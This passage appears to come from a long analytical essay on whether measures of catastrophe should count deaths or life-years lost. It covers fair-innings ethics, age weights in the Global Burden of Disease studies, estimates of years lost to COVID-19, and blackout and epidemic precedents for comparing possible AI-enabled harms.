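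The table applies these rules to the single dose, first with equal gains and then with a larger gain for the older patient.

| Rule | Both would gain 10 years | The 20-year-old would gain 10 years, the 75-year-old 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most life-years | tie | 75-year-old |
| Harris's cut-off (at 70) | 20-year-old | 20-year-old |
| Lockwood's younger-first rule | 20-year-old | 20-year-old |
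| Williams's weights | 20-year-old | depends on how strong the weights are |
| Complete lives system | unclear | unclear |

The complete lives system gives no clear answer because the 20-year-old would die at 30 even with the drug, well short of a complete life.

Critics objected that the system discriminates unfairly against children and gives too little guidance in central cases. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) replied that their disagreement with two of these critics, Kerstein and Bognar, was smaller than it looked. Kerstein and Bognar also prioritized adolescents over infants, though for a different reason. The larger difference was that they wanted to treat the sickest first and take quality of life into account.

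### Age weights in the Global Burden of Disease studies

The early Global Burden of Disease studies put age into the DALY itself. They multiplied each year of life by

C × x × exp(−βx)

where x is the person's age in that year, β is 0.04 and C is 0.1658. A year counts as 0.16 at age 1 and 1.11 at age 10. The weight peaks at 1.52 at age 25, then falls to 0.90 at 60 and 0.54 at 80. *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time* explains that the designers chose C so that the world's total DALYs in 1990 would be the same with or without the weights. The weights therefore moved burden from some ages to others without changing the total.

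The loss from a death is the sum of the weights over all the years the victim could have expected to live. Here are the results for the 2024 US life table, with and without the 3% discount rate that the studies also used:

| Age at death | Life-years lost | With age weights | With age weights and 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.0 | 85.3 | 33.0 |
| 15 | 64.6 | 73.0 | 36.7 |
| 25 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 |
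| 40 | 41.0 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| 65 | 19.7 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| 80 | 9.4 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

With age weights alone, a newborn's death still counts the most, because a newborn loses all the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. Adding discounting reduces the value of those distant years, so a death at 15 counts more than one at birth. A death at 25 counts about six times as much as a death at 80 in plain life-years, 13 times as much with age weights, and eight times as much with both adjustments.

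Murray (1994), in *Quantifying the burden of disease*, based these weights on how children and old people depend on adults. If a parent falls ill, the children suffer too. The weights therefore had little to do with fair innings, and Tsuchiya classes them as a matter of efficiency, not fairness.

Persad and colleagues object that the same reasoning would give extra weight to the years of high earners and carers. They compare it to the committees in 1960s Seattle that favored parents and churchgoers for scarce dialysis machines. Tsuchiya reports that the designers answered that everyone passes through the same ages, but not through the same jobs and incomes. This explains why they weighted by age and not by income, but it doesn't show that a measure of health should count a person's usefulness to others at all.

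Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-adjusted life years*, called the implications of the age weights unacceptable. According to *Health statistics and information systems*, the original 1990 study and the 2004 update used them, but the 2001–2 study gave every age the same weight. IHME, the institute that now runs the studies, dropped the weights in the 2010 edition after consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. The study team reasoned that DALYs should measure only health.

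Other researchers can still apply age weights. *Pulmonary impairment after tuberculosis and its contribution to TB burden* gives the formula with an extra constant, K, which is 1 for full age weights and 0 for none. *Impact of the Burden of COVID-19 in Italy* set K to 1 a decade after the official studies had stopped using age weights, so its totals are not directly comparable with theirs.

### Counting years only up to 70

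Counting only the years lost before age 70 amounts to a strict fair-innings rule, though an analyst may think of it as a technical choice. Tsuchiya shows that Callahan's and Daniels's cut-offs can be combined with a count of healthy years by giving zero weight to every year gained past the cut-off. Leaving the years lost after 70 out of a death toll also gives them zero weight.

In plain life-years, a death at 25 counts just under three times as much as a death at 65. If the count stops at age 70, those deaths count as 45 and 5 years lost, a ratio of nine to one, and a death at 71 counts as no loss.

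This is harsher than anything Harris proposed. His cut-off only broke ties, and it never implied that an old person's death was no loss.

### What age stands in for

If fairness depends on how much good life people have had, age at death is only a rough measure of that amount. Two people may both die at 60, one after a healthy life and the other after 60 years of severe illness. Williams calls age at death no more than a first approximation, so his version counts QALYs.

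Counting QALYs also changes the argument about disability. Suppose one 60-year-old has always been healthy and another has lived since birth at a health score of 0.55, so they have had 60 and 33 QALYs. With the illustrative weights above, the healthy person's weight is 70/60, or about 1.2, and the disabled person's is 70/33, or about 2.1. If doctors could give either of them 20 more years in their usual health, the gains would be 20 and 11 QALYs before weighting, but about 23 for each after weighting.

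So for someone disabled since birth, these weights exactly cancel the double jeopardy that Harris objected to. But they hardly help someone who became disabled last year, because that person's lifetime total is still close to 60.

However, the measure needs far more information. Thebaut, Weil-Dubuc and Wittwer (2022), in *The Philosophical Justifications of the “Fair Innings Argument” and Related Controversies*, point out that it is difficult to learn about people's health over their entire lives. Tsuchiya notes that Williams's weights are also lower for a member of a long-lived group than for someone of the same age from a short-lived one. Anyone applying a law that measured disasters this way would need to know the victims' medical histories, and perhaps their social class, to judge how bad an attack was.

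Thebaut and colleagues also doubt that an early death is unjust merely because it is tragic. They argue that if every misfortune were an injustice, nobody could satisfy justice. They consider three possible grounds for fair innings: an equal opportunity for well-being, equal time to carry out a plan of life, and equal time to come to terms with dying. They find limits to all three. For instance, people revise their plans as death approaches, so it is hard to say how much time a plan requires. Daniels himself later came to think that valuing a long life is only one of many views of a good life, and that a society should adopt an age rule only after fair public deliberation.

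### Longer lives

A fair innings has no natural length. Tsuchiya points out that the usual figure of 75 to 80 years is close to the median age at death in rich countries, and that a society where half the people died before 50 would probably set it at 50 or lower. A standard that follows life expectancy entitles each generation to more years than the last. The standard could follow a biological limit instead, but medicine might one day extend that limit by slowing aging, and then nobody could say when a person had lived long enough.

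In *‘Fair innings’ in the face of ageing and demographic change*, Hazra, Gulliford and Rudisill (2017) counted 125 million people aged 80 and over worldwide, a number the United Nations expected to triple by 2050. They think rising longevity supports a stronger stand against ageism, and they dispute that it unfairly burdens the young.

Persad and colleagues reply that people in each society need only agree that a complete life is important, however they define it. That may be enough for a hospital allocating hearts this year. But a measure of disasters has to compare events decades apart and in different countries. A definition of a complete life that varied with time and place would give different scores to two attacks that killed people of the same ages.

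### Lifetime health or present need

Williams's weights apply to all health care, not only to treatments that save lives. If a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old have the same painful illness and would get the same relief, the weights favor the younger patient, who can expect fewer years of life in total. The Norwegian economist Erik Nord has argued for setting priorities by severity instead, meaning how badly off patients are now and will be without treatment. Williams's *The 'fair innings argument' deserves a fairer hearing!* (2001) responds to Nord and another economist, Magnus Johannesson.

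Persad and colleagues argue that when a treatment is permanently scarce, the present severity of patients' illnesses is a morally arbitrary basis for choosing who gets it. A patient whose liver is failing slowly may be just as badly off later, when no liver is available. Among people killed in a disaster, present severity would not distinguish the young from the old, since all of them died.

### Whom people say they would save

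Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, surveyed about 3,000 American households. In a national sample in the fall of 1991, people chose between a program that would save 60-year-olds and one that would save 20-year-olds or 40-year-olds. The table shows how many 60-year-olds the median respondent treated as equal to one younger person, alongside the ratios that two ways of counting years would give.

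| Age of younger person | Equivalent number of 60-year-olds | Ratio of life-years left, 2024 US table | Ratio of years short of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 (7 in the paper's abstract) | about 2.5 | 5 |
| 30 | 11 | about 2.1 | 4 |
| 40 | 7 | about 1.7 | 3 |

People favored the young much more strongly than either way of counting would. Neither explains why they favored 30-year-olds over 20-year-olds. Cropper and colleagues suggest that society may put a special value on people who are raising young children. Old and young respondents gave similar answers. Men and college graduates favored the young more strongly than others did.

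Using these figures as weights on life-years would count the age difference twice, because a death at 20 already involves about two and a half times as many lost years as one at 60. Multiplying the 20-year-old's lost years by eight would make that death count 20 times as much, far more than the median respondent said. To reproduce the survey's answer, an analyst should weight each of those years by only about three.

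An analyst can give extra weight to youth without double counting, because the years people have had differ from the years they have lost, as the single dose shows. Some critics think any such weight counts youth twice, since life-years already favor the young. Double counting happens only when a weight already includes the remaining years, as the survey's does, and an analyst multiplies it by those years again.

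Support for the young is strongest when the ages are far apart. In a British survey by Lewis and Charny, described in *Healthcare Priorities*, 94% would save a 5-year-old over a 70-year-old and 80% would save a 35-year-old over a 60-year-old. When the choice was between children of 2 and 8, 21% chose the 8-year-old and 54% gave no answer. The first choice was easy for 74% of respondents, and the last for only 8%. *Valuing child and adolescent health* likewise found that people in British focus groups were much more willing to put the young first when the alternative was someone over 70 or 80. These answers fit a loose age cut-off better than Lockwood's rule of always saving the younger person.

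The largest study is the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018. Website visitors in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Sparing the young was among the three strongest preferences, along with sparing people over animals and sparing more lives over fewer. The visitors were volunteers, not a random sample, and a choice between cartoon figures may not show what people would accept as public policy.

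During the COVID-19 pandemic, *Which factors should be included in triage?* asked members of the British public whom doctors should treat when they couldn't treat everyone. Participants favored a younger patient even when both patients had the same chance of survival and the same number of years to live, which closely matches the single-dose example. But they didn't consider only age. When the choice was between a frail 66-year-old and a fitter 82-year-old, more participants chose the 82-year-old.

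However, the same article cites a German study that found no support for using age to set priorities. In another study, older people didn't at first favor saving the young, but did after imagining that they might be either the older or the younger patient.

Preferences for favoring the young also seem weaker when treatments improve health without saving a life. *Reference‐dependent age weighting of quality‐adjusted life years* found average weights of only 0.62 to 0.63 in favor of the young, on a scale where 0.5 means equal treatment.

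*A qualitative study to understand public views on the relative value* (De Silva, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a recent systematic review that found the public willing to put children's health before adults'. The results varied with how researchers asked the question, the age of the child, and whether the treatment lengthened or improved life. De Silva and colleagues also interviewed 41 Australians. Parents often stressed that adults have children to look after, while adolescents tended to favor younger people. Some adults objected to setting priorities by age at all.

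### From sharing treatment to measuring a disaster

The fair innings argument was meant for deciding who gets treatment when there isn't enough for everyone. A catastrophe threshold doesn't involve that choice, because when an attack kills a 20-year-old and a 75-year-old, neither death gives the other person more time.

Most versions therefore offer little help in judging how bad the attack was. Harris's rule compares two people's claims to one rescue, and Daniels's divides health care between the stages of one life. Persad and colleagues limit theirs to persistently scarce life-saving treatments, and present it as a framework, not an algorithm that could produce a score. They also criticize the old DALY weights for including age in the measure of outcomes. They think a year of life is equally valuable to everyone, and that the young should have priority because years ought to be shared fairly.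 So someone can strongly favor the young when allocating hospital treatment and still want a disaster measure that ignores age.

Anand and Hanson made a related complaint in 1997, that supporters of the DALY didn't distinguish between measuring the burden of disease and allocating resources. The same distinction limits the surveys as evidence for a threshold, because respondents were asked whom to save, and someone who would save the 20-year-old first might still think the 75-year-old's death an equal loss.

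Williams's version carries over better because it concerns outcomes and whole lifetimes, not the sharing of resources. Williams holds that unequal lifetimes are bad in themselves, and an attack on a school makes lifetimes more unequal even when no one is rationing resources.

But inequality can't be all that matters, because an attack that killed only people over 90 would make lifetimes more equal, and hardly anyone would call that an improvement. Williams's weights avoid this conclusion because they reduce the value of an old person's lost years without making it zero or negative. In the illustration above, a death at 80 counts as 8.2 weighted years and a death at 25 as 154, which raises the ratio between them from about 6 to 1 in plain life-years to about 19 to 1. A legislature using such weights would have to decide how much it dislikes unequal lifetimes, and a different answer could easily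 halve or double that ratio.

A defender of fair innings might reply that a threshold does share out a scarce resource, the attention of companies that have to plan for catastrophic risks. Staff who work on one danger do have less time for another. But California's law requires large developers to address every risk that meets the definition, so including a danger to old people doesn't remove a danger to the young. Fair innings would apply more directly after an attack, if hospitals had too few ventilators for the survivors. It would then help doctors decide whom to treat, without changing how many people had already died.

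## What COVID-19 showed about age and measured burden

COVID-19 killed mostly older people, but people under 65 accounted for more than half of the life-years lost. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2023* (2023) estimates that 2020 and 2021 saw 14.9 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without a pandemic) and 336.8 million life-years lost, an average of more than 22 years per death.

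| Age at death | Share of excess deaths | Share of life-years lost |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 | 5% | 10% |
| 45 to 64 | 31% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 64% | 43% |

An earlier estimate, in *Years of life lost to COVID-19 in 81 countries* (Pifarré i Arolas, Acosta and colleagues, 2021), started from 1,279,866 deaths that countries had attributed to the disease by January 6, 2021. It counted each death as the remaining life expectancy for the victim's age and country, for a total of 20.5 million life-years, or 16 per death. Victims were 72.9 years old on average. Most were over 75, but that group accounted for only 25% of the life-years lost. Those who died between 55 and 75 accounted for 44.9%, and younger victims for 30.2%.

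Goldstein and Lee (2020) estimate in *Demographic perspectives on the mortality of COVID-19 and other epidemics* that each COVID-19 death in the United States took an average of 11.7 years of life. They averaged the age pattern of COVID-19 death rates in eight countries, scaled it to an illustrative one million American deaths, and used a life table that allows for future changes in survival. The average American had 45.8 years left to live, so an epidemic that killed a million Americans at random would have taken almost four times as many life-years.

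The death rate from COVID-19 rose by about 11% with each year of age, and the death rate from all causes rises by about 10%, so the virus came close to multiplying the existing risk at each age by a similar factor. Goldstein and Lee express this as temporary aging. About 750,000 Americans die in an ordinary three months. A million more deaths in that time would multiply the risk by 2.33, which is equivalent to aging about 8.5 years (ln(2.33) / 0.10). For those three months, a 30-year-old would face the normal risk of someone aged 38.5, and an 80-year-old that of someone aged 88.5.

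### Compared with influenza, AIDS and opioids

Goldstein and Lee compared their million deaths with the deaths from three earlier American epidemics. For each epidemic, they looked up the remaining life expectancy at the victims' average age. The life-years in the table are that figure multiplied by the number of deaths. The last column compares each epidemic's loss with the life-years lost to deaths from all causes in an ordinary year of the period.

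| Epidemic | Deaths | Average age at death | Years left at that age | Life-years lost | Multiple of an ordinary year's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918 | 675,000 | 30 | 38.8 | 26.2 million | 1.26 |
| HIV/AIDS, 1985–2013 | 675,000 | 40 | 38.0 | 25.7 million | 1.09 |
| Opioid overdoses, 1999–2018 | 770,000 | 42 | 38.8 | 29.9 million | 1.23 |
| COVID-19, one-million scenario | 1,000,000 | 80 | 9.6 | 9.6 million | 0.31 |

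COVID-19 ranks first by deaths and last by life-years. The figure of 9.6 years per death is an approximation that leaves out the effect of the few young victims, but even at 11.7 years per death, COVID-19 would account for less than half as many life-years as any of the others. The scenario was plausible, since the United States passed a million recorded COVID-19 deaths in 2022.

The 1918 figure depends heavily on the life table. Goldstein and Lee used one from 1933, when a 30-year-old could expect to live 38.8 more years. The 2024 US table gives a 30-year-old 50.3 more years, and using that figure would raise the influenza toll from 26 million to 34 million life-years. The old table is better for estimating what those people lost, and the new one for estimating how bad the same deaths would be today.

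Counts of deaths and life-years lost don't show how fast an epidemic kills. In an average year, AIDS caused only 4% as many lost life-years as ordinary mortality did, and opioids 6%, while the COVID-19 scenario reaches 31% in a single year. A million deaths in a few months can overwhelm hospitals and mortuaries. Goldstein and Lee point out that people in the slower epidemics suffer for years before they die, and a count of life-years lost leaves out that suffering too.

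### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the average loss run from about 9 years to more than 22, and much of the spread has little to do with the virus. The method alone can change the result severalfold. Ferenci (2022), in *The Author Replies*, calculated the loss from the same Hungarian deaths, all of people over 50, in seven ways:

| Method | Life-years lost | Per death |
|---|---|---|
| Years short of age 70 | 94,058 | 2.4 |
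| Years short of age 75 | 172,642 | 4.4 |
| Years short of age 80 | 282,353 | 7.1 |
| Hungarian life table, adjusted for illness | 370,820 | 9.4 |
| Hungarian life table | 423,264 | 10.7 |
| Years short of age 85 | 425,594 | 10.8 |
| Global Burden of Disease reference table | 708,695 | 17.9 |

The highest total is seven and a half times the lowest. A COVID-19 figure is therefore comparable with one for another disaster only if both use the same method.

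The age of the population also matters. In the 81-country data, people over 75 lost more life-years in total than people under 55 in richer countries, and fewer in poorer ones. *Beyond death counts* (Niewiadomski, Wojtasik and Łyszczarz, 2026) estimated 1,540,034 excess deaths and 16.7 million life-years lost in the European Union and Norway from 2020 through 2023. That is 10.8 years per death, less than half of WHO's worldwide average, although differences in method may explain part of the gap.

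Using excess deaths instead of recorded deaths mainly changes the total number of life-years lost. Pifarré i Arolas and colleagues compared the two in 19 countries and found that recorded deaths might understate the life-years lost by a factor of three on average. The two methods agreed in Belgium, but in Croatia, Greece and South Korea the excess-death figure was more than 12 times as high.

The higher figure could still be wrong. An excess depends on a forecast of how many people would have died anyway, and where COVID-19 had killed few people, even a small forecast error can exceed the true excess. *Years of Life Lost to COVID‐19 and Related Mortality Indicators* (Rousson and Locatelli, 2024) used 2019 death rates as its baseline and found that South Korea lost 92,700 fewer life-years in 2020 than expected, which suggests no hidden toll, whereas the higher figure suggests a large one.

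Excess deaths also include indirect effects, such as deaths from delayed treatment, and they can be negative. New Zealand, for example, lost 37,800 fewer life-years than expected in 2020. A calculation from recorded COVID-19 deaths cannot be negative, so it leaves out any deaths from other causes that a country's precautions prevented.

### Would the victims have died soon anyway?

Many people who died of COVID-19 were already ill, but an ordinary life table assigns them the average remaining years for their age. Hanlon, Chadwick and colleagues (2021) tested how much this exaggerates the loss. They used an Italian report on 710 victims, which listed how many had each of 11 long-term conditions, such as heart failure, diabetes and dementia, and how many had none, one, two, or three or more. The report didn't show which conditions occurred together, so the researchers simulated 10,000 patients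 with plausible combinations. They then used the health records of about 850,000 people aged 50 and over in Wales to estimate how long such patients would have lived.

The adjustment reduced the average loss from 14 years to 11.6 for men and from 12 to 9.4 for women. Different assumptions about how the illnesses cluster gave results from 11.1 to 13.5 years for men and from 9.2 to 10.9 for women.

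The adjustment is modest because illness is so common in old age that ordinary life tables already reflect it. Half of the Italian victims had at least three of the 11 conditions, but many people with that many conditions live for years. Individual losses still varied widely. A man over 80 with none of the conditions lost about seven years, and one with eight of them lost two. Some of the drop from 14 to 11.6 years may not be due to illness, since the first figure comes from an international standard table and the second from survival in Wales.

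Ferenci had better data on the victims because Hungary published the age, sex and illnesses of every person who died. Among 27,837 people over 50 who died, the average loss was 10.5 years on the Hungarian life table and 9.2 after adjusting for the same 11 conditions. Ferenci used the Welsh survival estimates but scaled them to Hungarian life expectancy, so the 12% drop is a cleaner measure of the effect of illness.

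Even so, 12% may be too low. The Hungarian records were free text, full of typing errors and inconsistent abbreviations, and only 15.8% of them listed three or more of the conditions. Unless Hungarian victims were much healthier than Italian ones, the records probably left out much of their illness. Neither study had data on how severe the illnesses were. Hanlon and colleagues also warn that their estimate fits hospital patients better than care-home residents, who have shorter life expectancies and made up a large share of the dead.

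Wyper, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Years of life lost methods must remain fully equitable and accountable* that nobody should subtract years for existing illness. They think a fatal road accident, for example, should not count for less when the victim was frail. They argue that life-year totals are useful mainly for comparisons, which become invalid if analysts subtract years for illness in COVID-19 deaths but not in deaths from other causes. Poorer groups have more illness, so the adjustment would also reduce their counted losses the most and could direct help away from them.

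Ferenci accepts that few countries have the data to adjust consistently, but notes that comparisons over time within one country still work if the method stays the same. Wyper and colleagues have a good case for a shared, unadjusted standard for ranking causes of death. But that standard doesn't show how much longer the particular people who died would have lived, which many people wanted to know in 2020.

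### The loss from an ordinary death

Ferenci estimates 9.2 years of life lost per COVID-19 death, or 10.5 without adjustment. Both figures are below the norm of 11.1 for ordinary Hungarian deaths, which might suggest that people who died of COVID-19 lost fewer years than people who die ordinarily.

The comparison slightly understates the victims' loss relative to the norm, though. The norm covers a whole cohort from birth, including the few who die young and lose many decades, while the COVID-19 figures leave out everyone under 50. A norm for people over 50 would be lower.

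More seriously, if ordinary deaths "lose" 11 years each, a large average doesn't show that the supposed cause shortened anyone's life. *Years of life lost estimates cannot always be taken at face value* (Rubo and Czuppon, 2022) makes this point against Hanlon and colleagues with a made-up example. Jackfruit becomes popular in a town, and a scientist looks up the remaining life expectancy of every regular jackfruit eater who dies. The average is 10 years, so the scientist concludes that jackfruit is shortening lives, even though the fruit is harmless.

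Matching people by illness reduces the error but doesn't remove it, since those who died were still the first to die among people like them. Rubo and Czuppon contrast this with a man who dies of a brain tumor at 40. Hardly anything else was likely to kill him at that age, so it is fair to say he lost about 45 years. They place COVID-19 somewhere between the two cases because it often killed people in combination with poor health.

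One possible correction is to subtract the norm. For Italy, Rubo and Czuppon calculate norms of 9.5 years for men and 8 for women, and subtracting these would cut the unadjusted losses to about 4.5 and 4 years. They suggest subtracting only a fraction of the norm, depending on how certain the cause of death is, because subtracting all of it would give a negative loss for the victims of a serial killer who targets the old. They couldn't work out that fraction for COVID-19 from the available data, and until someone can, they would use the figures only for comparisons with other studies.

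Ages at death can't show how long the victims would otherwise have lived, much as death rates can't show how air pollution's harm is divided among people. But other evidence narrows the range of estimates. COVID-19 plainly raised the total number of deaths, which eating jackfruit would not do. If most victims had been within a year or two of death, deaths should later have fallen far below normal.

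Niewiadomski and colleagues' figures allow a rough check of whether most of the pandemic's victims had only a year or two left to live. If they did, deaths should have dropped well below the expected number soon afterward. In six central and eastern European countries, about 537,000 more people died than expected from 2020 through 2022. In 2023, about 12,000 fewer died than expected, or about 2% of the earlier excess. The 2023 estimate could be wrong by tens of thousands in either direction, and continuing COVID-19 deaths may have hidden part of the dip. Still, so small a dip is hard to reconcile with the idea that most victims were that close to death.

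Rousson and Locatelli use a better comparison with ordinary deaths, setting the percentage rise in deaths against the percentage rise in life-years lost. Among American men in 2020, deaths rose by 18.1% after adjustment for age and life-years lost by 18.5%, so the extra deaths had nearly the same age pattern as ordinary ones. Among Belgian men, deaths rose by 15.0% but life-years lost by only 10.4%, so the extra deaths occurred at older ages than usual. Among Canadian men, deaths rose by 5.7% and life-years lost by 8.2%, so the extra deaths occurred at younger ages than usual.

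The same loss can also look large or small depending on the denominator. Americans lost 7.6 million more life-years than expected in 2020, or 8.5 days per person. The average for American men was 10.2 days, although their life expectancy at birth fell by 2.2 years. Both figures are correct, because life expectancy at birth assumes a whole lifetime at 2020's death rates, while the 10.2 days are the average loss from one year at those rates among men alive at the time.

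### Totals through 2023

WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) raises the toll to 22.1 million excess deaths from 2020 through 2023, about three times the 7.0 million that countries reported as COVID-19. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million, and the excess fell to 3.3 million in 2023. *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries*, which gives the latest Global Burden of Disease figures, also shows a rise, with deaths from all causes going from 55.2 million in 2019 to 65.9 million in 2021.

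Researchers will probably never replace these estimates with a full count. WHO has meaningful information on the cause of death for only about one in five of the 61 million people who died in 2023.

Niewiadomski and colleagues add a third unit for Europe, productive life-years, which counts only the years between death and the usual age of leaving work. Men account for 54.8% of the excess deaths, 58.0% of the life-years lost and 75.6% of the productive life-years lost. Italy, Poland, Germany, France and Spain had the largest losses, in that order, by both deaths and life-years, but Poland ranks first and Italy third by productive life-years. Counting life-years instead of deaths thus made little difference to the ranking of countries that lost people of broadly similar ages, but excluding years past working age changed it.

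The totals are uncertain. The 95% ranges for Europe are 0.9 to 2.2 million deaths and 7.6 to 25.8 million life-years lost.

Estimates of how many deaths vaccines prevented differ even more. Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, modeled how the virus would have spread without vaccines and concluded that vaccination prevented 14.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 185 countries in its first year. John Ioannidis of Stanford and colleagues later estimated both the lives and the life-years that vaccination saved worldwide up to October 2024. HealthDay's *Study estimates COVID-19 vaccinations prevented more than 2.5 million deaths* (2025) reports their main estimate as about one death averted per 5,400 doses, with a plausible range of 1.4 million to 4.0 million deaths. The earlier estimate is more than five times as high for a much shorter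 period, and counting life-years instead of deaths would not resolve that disagreement.

However, life-years can sharpen a comparison between groups. Hulíková Tesárková and Dzúrová (2022), in *COVID-19*, studied all 5,797 COVID-19 deaths in Czechia from October through December 2021. Fully vaccinated people made up 40.6% of the deaths but 35.1% of the life-years lost. On average, each of them lost about a fifth fewer years than the other victims. The share of deaths alone would therefore give too gloomy a picture of the vaccines, but even the life-year share is little help in judging how well they worked without the number of vaccinated people at each age.

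### Lives and life-years in the lockdown debate

In the spring of 2020, most official reports counted deaths, while some critics of the British lockdown based their arguments on years of life lost. Hanlon and colleagues cite journalist Toby Young's article *Has the government overreacted to the Coronavirus Crisis?* in connection with the claim that victims had lost only one or two years each.

They say such low figures come from wrongly using life expectancy at birth. The Italian men who died were 77.4 years old on average, and the women were 81.1. Subtracting those ages from the English life expectancies at birth that Turner and colleagues cite gives 2.3 years lost for men and 2.2 for women. The correct method gives about five times as many years for men and four times as many for women, even after adjusting for illness. Hanlon and colleagues concluded that health agencies should publish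 life-years alongside deaths, because commentators would otherwise supply bad estimates.

Goldstein and Lee's American figures show how much depended on the unit. They compared an uncontrolled epidemic that killed 2 million people with one that social distancing held to 250,000 deaths. They deliberately made the harsh assumption that distancing caused the whole economic decline, which put its cost at about $1.6 trillion in lost output. The middle column of the table gives their estimates of the benefit, and the last column recalculates them using two life-years lost per death.

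| Value placed on 1.75 million deaths avoided | 11.7 years lost per death | 2 years lost per death |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million per death | $17.5 trillion | $17.5 trillion |
| $500,000 per life-year | $10.2 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| $125,000 per life-year | $2.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion |

If each death means 11.7 lost years of life, the benefit of distancing exceeds its cost whether we count deaths or life-years. If each death means two lost years, the benefit still far exceeds the cost when we count deaths, but it about equals the cost or falls clearly below it when we count life-years. Counting in life-years therefore supported the critics' case only when combined with their low estimate of the years lost.

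The choice of unit could still have mattered if distancing had prevented fewer deaths. If it had prevented 500,000, the benefit would have been $5 trillion at the price per death, $2.9 trillion at the higher price per life-year and $0.7 trillion at the lower one. Only the last figure is below the cost. The choice of unit cannot settle how many deaths distancing prevented, or how much the economy would have shrunk anyway as frightened people stayed at home.

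Some people also died because they avoided hospitals or couldn't get treatment. If they were younger on average than the people COVID-19 killed, they would account for a larger share of life-years lost than of deaths.

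## How the unit changes comparisons between AI harms

In past events that resemble AI-enabled harms, the people killed lost an average of about 10 to 60 years of life each, depending on the event. Counting life-years instead of deaths can therefore change the ratio between two such harms by a factor of up to about six. This reverses some rankings, but forecasts of AI harms differ by far more than sixfold.

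Researchers have no AI-enabled pandemic or blackout to study, so they reason from ordinary disasters. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six AI risks with historical precedents and discusses where each comparison fails. It traces a biological attack from a capable model, through the release of a biological agent, to "mass injury and loss of lives", but does not specify the ages of the dead.

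Precedents are probably a better guide to the victims' ages than to their number. A blackout caused by hacking would leave people in cold homes just as one caused by freezing weather would, but an attacker might black out a larger area or choose the coldest week of the year.

Where a study doesn't give the average life-years lost per death, the figures below are new calculations that apply the 2024 US life table to victims in every country.

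### Epidemics

An engineered virus could kill mainly old people, as COVID-19 did, or many young adults, as influenza did in 1918. Goldstein and Lee estimate that each death cost an average of 11.7 years of life for COVID-19 and 38.8 for the 1918 influenza, though the second figure is rougher because they estimated the victims' average age from published graphs.

The gap between these two viruses is about as large as the gap between a COVID-like epidemic and a bomb in a crowd. Anyone comparing "biological risk" with "cyber risk" in life-years therefore has to say which virus they mean.

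The same virus also takes more years of life per death in a younger country. If it kills 1 in 10,000 people aged 30, and the risk rises by 11% with each year of age, as it did for COVID-19, it kills about 47 in 10,000 people aged 65 and 245 in 10,000 aged 80. For simplicity, suppose two countries of 10 million people each have only people of these three ages. The older country has 7 million people aged 30, 2 million aged 65 and 1 million aged 80. The younger one has 9.4 million, 500,000 and 100,000 at those ages.

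| | Deaths | Life-years lost | Life-years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older country | 34,600 | 451,000 | 13.0 |
| Younger country | 5,740 | 117,000 | 20.3 |

The older country's outbreak is worse in both units, with six times as many deaths but only about four times the loss of life-years. This fits the gap between the European and worldwide estimates for COVID-19. The example assumes that a patient of a given age is equally likely to survive in both countries. Weaker hospitals in the younger country would raise its death toll and might also change the ages of the dead.

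### Power failures

In the two blackouts with the best age data, most of the dead were old, though a blackout could also kill people of working age, for instance in crashes at dark junctions.

A winter storm overwhelmed the Texas grid in February 2021. The state's final count was 246 deaths, 147 of them among people aged 60 or older (Insurance Journal, 2022). If the older victims were 80 on average and the younger ones 40, each death took an average of about 22 years of life. Other plausible average ages give 19 to 28 years.

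The number of life-years lost per death differed greatly by cause. Cold killed 161 people, 125 of them 60 or older. The other 85 died from road accidents, carbon monoxide, fires, falls and interrupted treatment for existing illnesses, and only 22 of them were 60 or older. With the same assumed ages, about 16 life-years were lost per death from cold and about 33 per death from other causes. The other causes accounted for a third of the deaths but half of the life-years lost.

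The true toll may be much higher. In May 2021, when the official count was 151, BuzzFeed estimated that the storm had killed four or five times as many people, or roughly 600 to 750 (Texas Tribune, 2022).

Some of the missing victims may have lived in nursing homes. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that mortality was higher in the 231 Texas homes that lost power or water than in the others, particularly three to five weeks after the storm. If all the uncounted victims were 80, including them would raise the total years of life lost but lower the average per death from 22 to about 14.

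In *Lights Out*, Anderson and Bell used New York's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005 to estimate how many people would have died during the blackout of August 14–15, 2003, if the power had stayed on. They found about 90 extra deaths. Fox News reported that the city's health department had attributed only six deaths to the blackout, most of them from carbon monoxide. Accidents accounted for 12 of the 90 and cardiovascular disease for 38. Deaths stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout had not merely killed people who would have died a few days later.

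The Spanish blackout of April 28, 2025 is harder to interpret. In *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026) used 15 years of earlier data to predict deaths, then compared the prediction with the actual count. Over three days, Spain had 167 more deaths than predicted (95% interval 28 to 300). About 18 of the extra deaths were among people under 65, 50 among those aged 65 to 84, and 99 among those 85 or older. If the typical ages in these groups were 50, 75 and 90, the average loss was about 10 years of life per extra death.

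The New York blackout reportedly raised deaths most among people aged 65 to 74. A person who dies at those ages loses about 13 to 20 years of life. That range is the best available guess for the life-years lost per death in New York, though it leaves out every other age group.

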